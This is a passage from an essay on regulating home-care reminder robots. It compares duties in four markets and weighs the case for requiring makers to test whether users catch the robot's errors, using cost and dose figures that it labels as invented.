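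ISO 13482 includes hazards from a robot's incorrect decisions, but its 2014 edition covers robots that fetch things, physically assist people or carry them, not a stationary tabletop robot that gives reminders. IEC 63310, published in 2025, is a better match for home care because it concerns how well a robot performs its functions. Makers can measure that performance with a test, but to find the calibration gap they also need to measure how much users trust the robot.

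### One reminder robot in four markets

The table sets out the main duties for the invented reminder, assuming that it chats and forms a relationship with its owner.

| Market | Disclose | Test | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, ordinary product | That it is AI, unless obvious; safety warnings | Product risks, including those to older and disabled users | Technical documents, complaints and recalls |
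| EU, medical device | Also its purpose, performance and remaining risks | Safety and clinical performance, with an independent assessment from class IIa upwards | Also problems after sale and serious incidents |
| China | That it is AI; prominent risk warnings for older users | Safety before launch and after major changes; possibly an ethics review | System logs and records of major safety risks |
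| California | That it is not human, if users could be misled; its suicide-prevention procedure | Suicidal thoughts, using evidence-based methods | Crisis referrals, reported yearly from July 2027 |
| New York | That it is not human, at the start and every three hours | No accuracy test | A procedure for suicidal thoughts |

Makers in these markets don't have to find out whether users expect 2 errors in 100 or none. The EU's medical-device rules come closest, because they require makers to study how patients might misuse a device. Makers usually do this by following a usability standard, IEC 62366-1, which has them watch people perform tasks where a mistake could cause harm. The standard focuses on users' mistakes. A maker could also test whether users notice when the robot is wrong, but the usual procedure doesn't require this.

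### The case for requiring evidence about trust

The law already requires makers to measure some things that users cannot. Owners cannot learn a robot's error rate by living with it for a few weeks, but the maker can measure that rate and how people respond to the mistakes before anyone relies on the robot for medication.

Accuracy tests alone also miss much of the danger. The charmed user of the pill reminder took about eight times as many wrong pills as the careful user, even though the reminder's error rate was the same for both. A regulator that checked only the AI notice would not find the errors.

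A requirement would also reward makers for designs that help people catch mistakes. At present, a company that adds a label check or makes its robot speak plainly about medicines bears the cost. A competitor can advertise a more charming robot without publishing any figures, and buyers cannot easily compare the two.

### Objections to a requirement

Trial costs are a serious problem for small companies. The trial described earlier needed about 300 people for each version to rule out a 10-point rise in the share who accept a wrong announcement. With two versions and an invented figure of €400 per person, it would cost €240,000. Spread over 14,500 robots, the number of dolls that Hyodol says are in use, that is about €17 each. Spread over 500 robots, it is €480 each, which could keep a useful product off the market.

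A regulator could require fewer participants by accepting less precision. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so ruling out a 20-point rise would need about a quarter as many people as ruling out a 10-point rise. The regulator could instead set an absolute limit on how often users accept the robot's errors, which would require testing only the version on sale. With 100 participants, an observed rate of 40% would be uncertain by about 10 points either way, which is crude but more informative than no test. Software updates complicate both approaches, because a new language model can abruptly change the robot's accuracy and manner.

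Weak measures of trust are a better reason for caution. The Furhat robot would have passed a law that required users to estimate a robot's error rate accurately, because students judged its accuracy well, even though they usually went along with its mistakes. A company could also get better results by testing its robot on healthy, sceptical volunteers. Any required test should therefore measure how often the intended users act on a wrong instruction, with their estimates of the error rate as supporting evidence.

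More explanation is not a safe substitute for such a test. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, Pepper became more persuasive when it explained its data and decisions, but participants' measured understanding of those decisions stayed low. A regulator that judged robots by how much they explained would have rewarded a change that made people more willing to follow the robot, with no evidence that they knew when they should.

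The loss of useful warmth could do direct harm. Suppose that one in five owners unplugs a plain reminder and one in twenty unplugs a warm one. Without a reminder, an owner misses 73 doses a year, and with one she misses about 15. Owners of the plain robot check 30% of doses and owners of the warm one 20%, as in the design example. The average results, all from invented figures, are:

| Robot | Missed doses a year | Wrong pills a year |
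|---|---|---|
| Plain | 26.3 | 8.5 |
| Warm | 17.5 | 11.4 |

The warm robot prevents about 9 missed doses and causes about 3 extra wrong pills. It is the better choice unless a wrong pill does more than about three times as much harm as a missed one, which depends on the medicine. A rule that counted only misplaced trust would always exclude the warm robot, so a fair test would also count missed doses.

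A law aimed only at expressive robots would also be a mistake on present evidence. People followed wrong advice from plain machines and neutral chatbots too, and a smile usually made little difference. The requirement would make more sense if it covered any robot that gives instructions about medicines, or about anything else where a mistake could seriously injure someone, and exempted robots that only play word games. Makers could then choose any face they liked, provided that users still caught enough of the robot's errors.
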